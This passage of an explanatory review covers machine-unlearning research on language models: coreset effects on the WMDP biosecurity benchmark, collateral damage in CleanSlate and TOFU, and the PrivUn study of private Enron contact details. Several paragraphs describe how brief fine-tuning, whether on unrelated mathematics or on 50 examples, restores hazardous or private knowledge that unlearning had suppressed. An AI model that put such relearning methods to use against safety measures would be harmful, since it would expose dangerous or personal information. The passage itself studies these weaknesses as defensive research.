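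Pal and colleagues suspect that the texts in these benchmarks are so closely related that a few can stand in for the rest, but they didn't test this. In a separate experiment, they reduced small sets of texts to lists of keywords, such as the names of bacteria and drugs, to see whether a few important words drive the unlearning. Unlearning the keywords alone produced most of the effect. Afterwards, the model responded to biosecurity passages with gibberish, as it did after unlearning the full texts. It had probably learned to produce gibberish whenever the vocabulary appeared, and almost any sample of biosecurity papers contains enough of that vocabulary to teach it this.

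After brief fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as school mathematics problems, some models that had unlearned only a small set recovered the hazardous knowledge faster and more fully than models that had unlearned the full set.

### When the choice of texts matters

The coreset effect and the damage in CleanSlate may well have the same cause. If 5% of the texts are enough for unlearning, its effect must spread to the other 95%. This is useful in WMDP, where the aim is to remove a whole topic. The same kind of spread counts as damage in CleanSlate, because the texts outside the forget set are mostly other people's songs.

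The choice of texts matters little when the forget set covers one topic, the test measures general knowledge of that topic, and nobody checks closely related material. A broad exam is a weak check for damage to related material, because a model could lose a good deal of harmless biology without much change in its average score across many subjects.

The choice of data to forget matters much more when the items are separate and someone wants to keep an item's neighbours. Pal and colleagues expect the coreset effect to shrink if the items in a forget set are independent. They didn't test TOFU, but Kim and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Unlearning half of the learned facts about an author had no extra effect on the other half, so unlearning a random 5% of those facts would be a poor substitute for unlearning all of them.

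### Does forgetting spread to other people's records?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, seem to find the opposite for personal data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on contact details from the Enron emails and on news articles, then gave 19 unlearning methods only part of the private records. This imitates a company that can't find every private record in its training data.

Before unlearning, the model gave the correct contact detail for 14.5% of direct questions. After gradient ascent on a fifth of the records (the forget set), it did so for 0.5% of that set and 0.4% of the other records. Chen and colleagues then attacked the unlearned model by fine-tuning it on 50 examples, and the rates were again similar, at 54% for the forget set and 55% for the other records. A model that had never seen the records reached 13% after a lighter version of the same attack, so most of the information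 was still in the unlearned model.

Chen and colleagues call this spread a "ripple effect" and looked for what predicts it. How close two people were in the email network was almost uncorrelated with forgetting (−0.05). The best predictor was the inner product between a record's gradient and the average gradient of the forget set, with a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. A strong correlation is expected, because this inner product is the quantity in Kim and colleagues' approximation, and Chen and colleagues measure forgetting by the fall in the private detail's log-probability, which equals the rise in its loss.

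The two groups disagree about omitted facts largely because they differ in what they treat as normal damage from unlearning. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the probability of the omitted facts fell from 0.996 to 0.624, which would look like a strong ripple effect on its own. But facts about the retained authors fell just as far, so they conclude that the forgetting did not spread. Chen and colleagues have no such comparison, because every contact detail in their data is one that the model should forget and their retained data are news articles. Their questions also follow a single template, which asks for one detail about one person. Gradient ascent may simply have taught the model to fail at questions of that form, including questions about people who never requested deletion.

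Chen and colleagues' results show that the choice of records also matters under a fine-tuning attack. For direct questions, unlearning a random 5% of the records was enough to push correct answers below 1%. Under the attack, 50% to 70% of the details came back after unlearning small random sets. Unlearning the 10% of records whose gradients best matched the average gradient lowered this to 32%, about the same as unlearning a random half. But computing that average requires the gradients of all the private records, and Chen and colleagues assume that a company can find only some of them.
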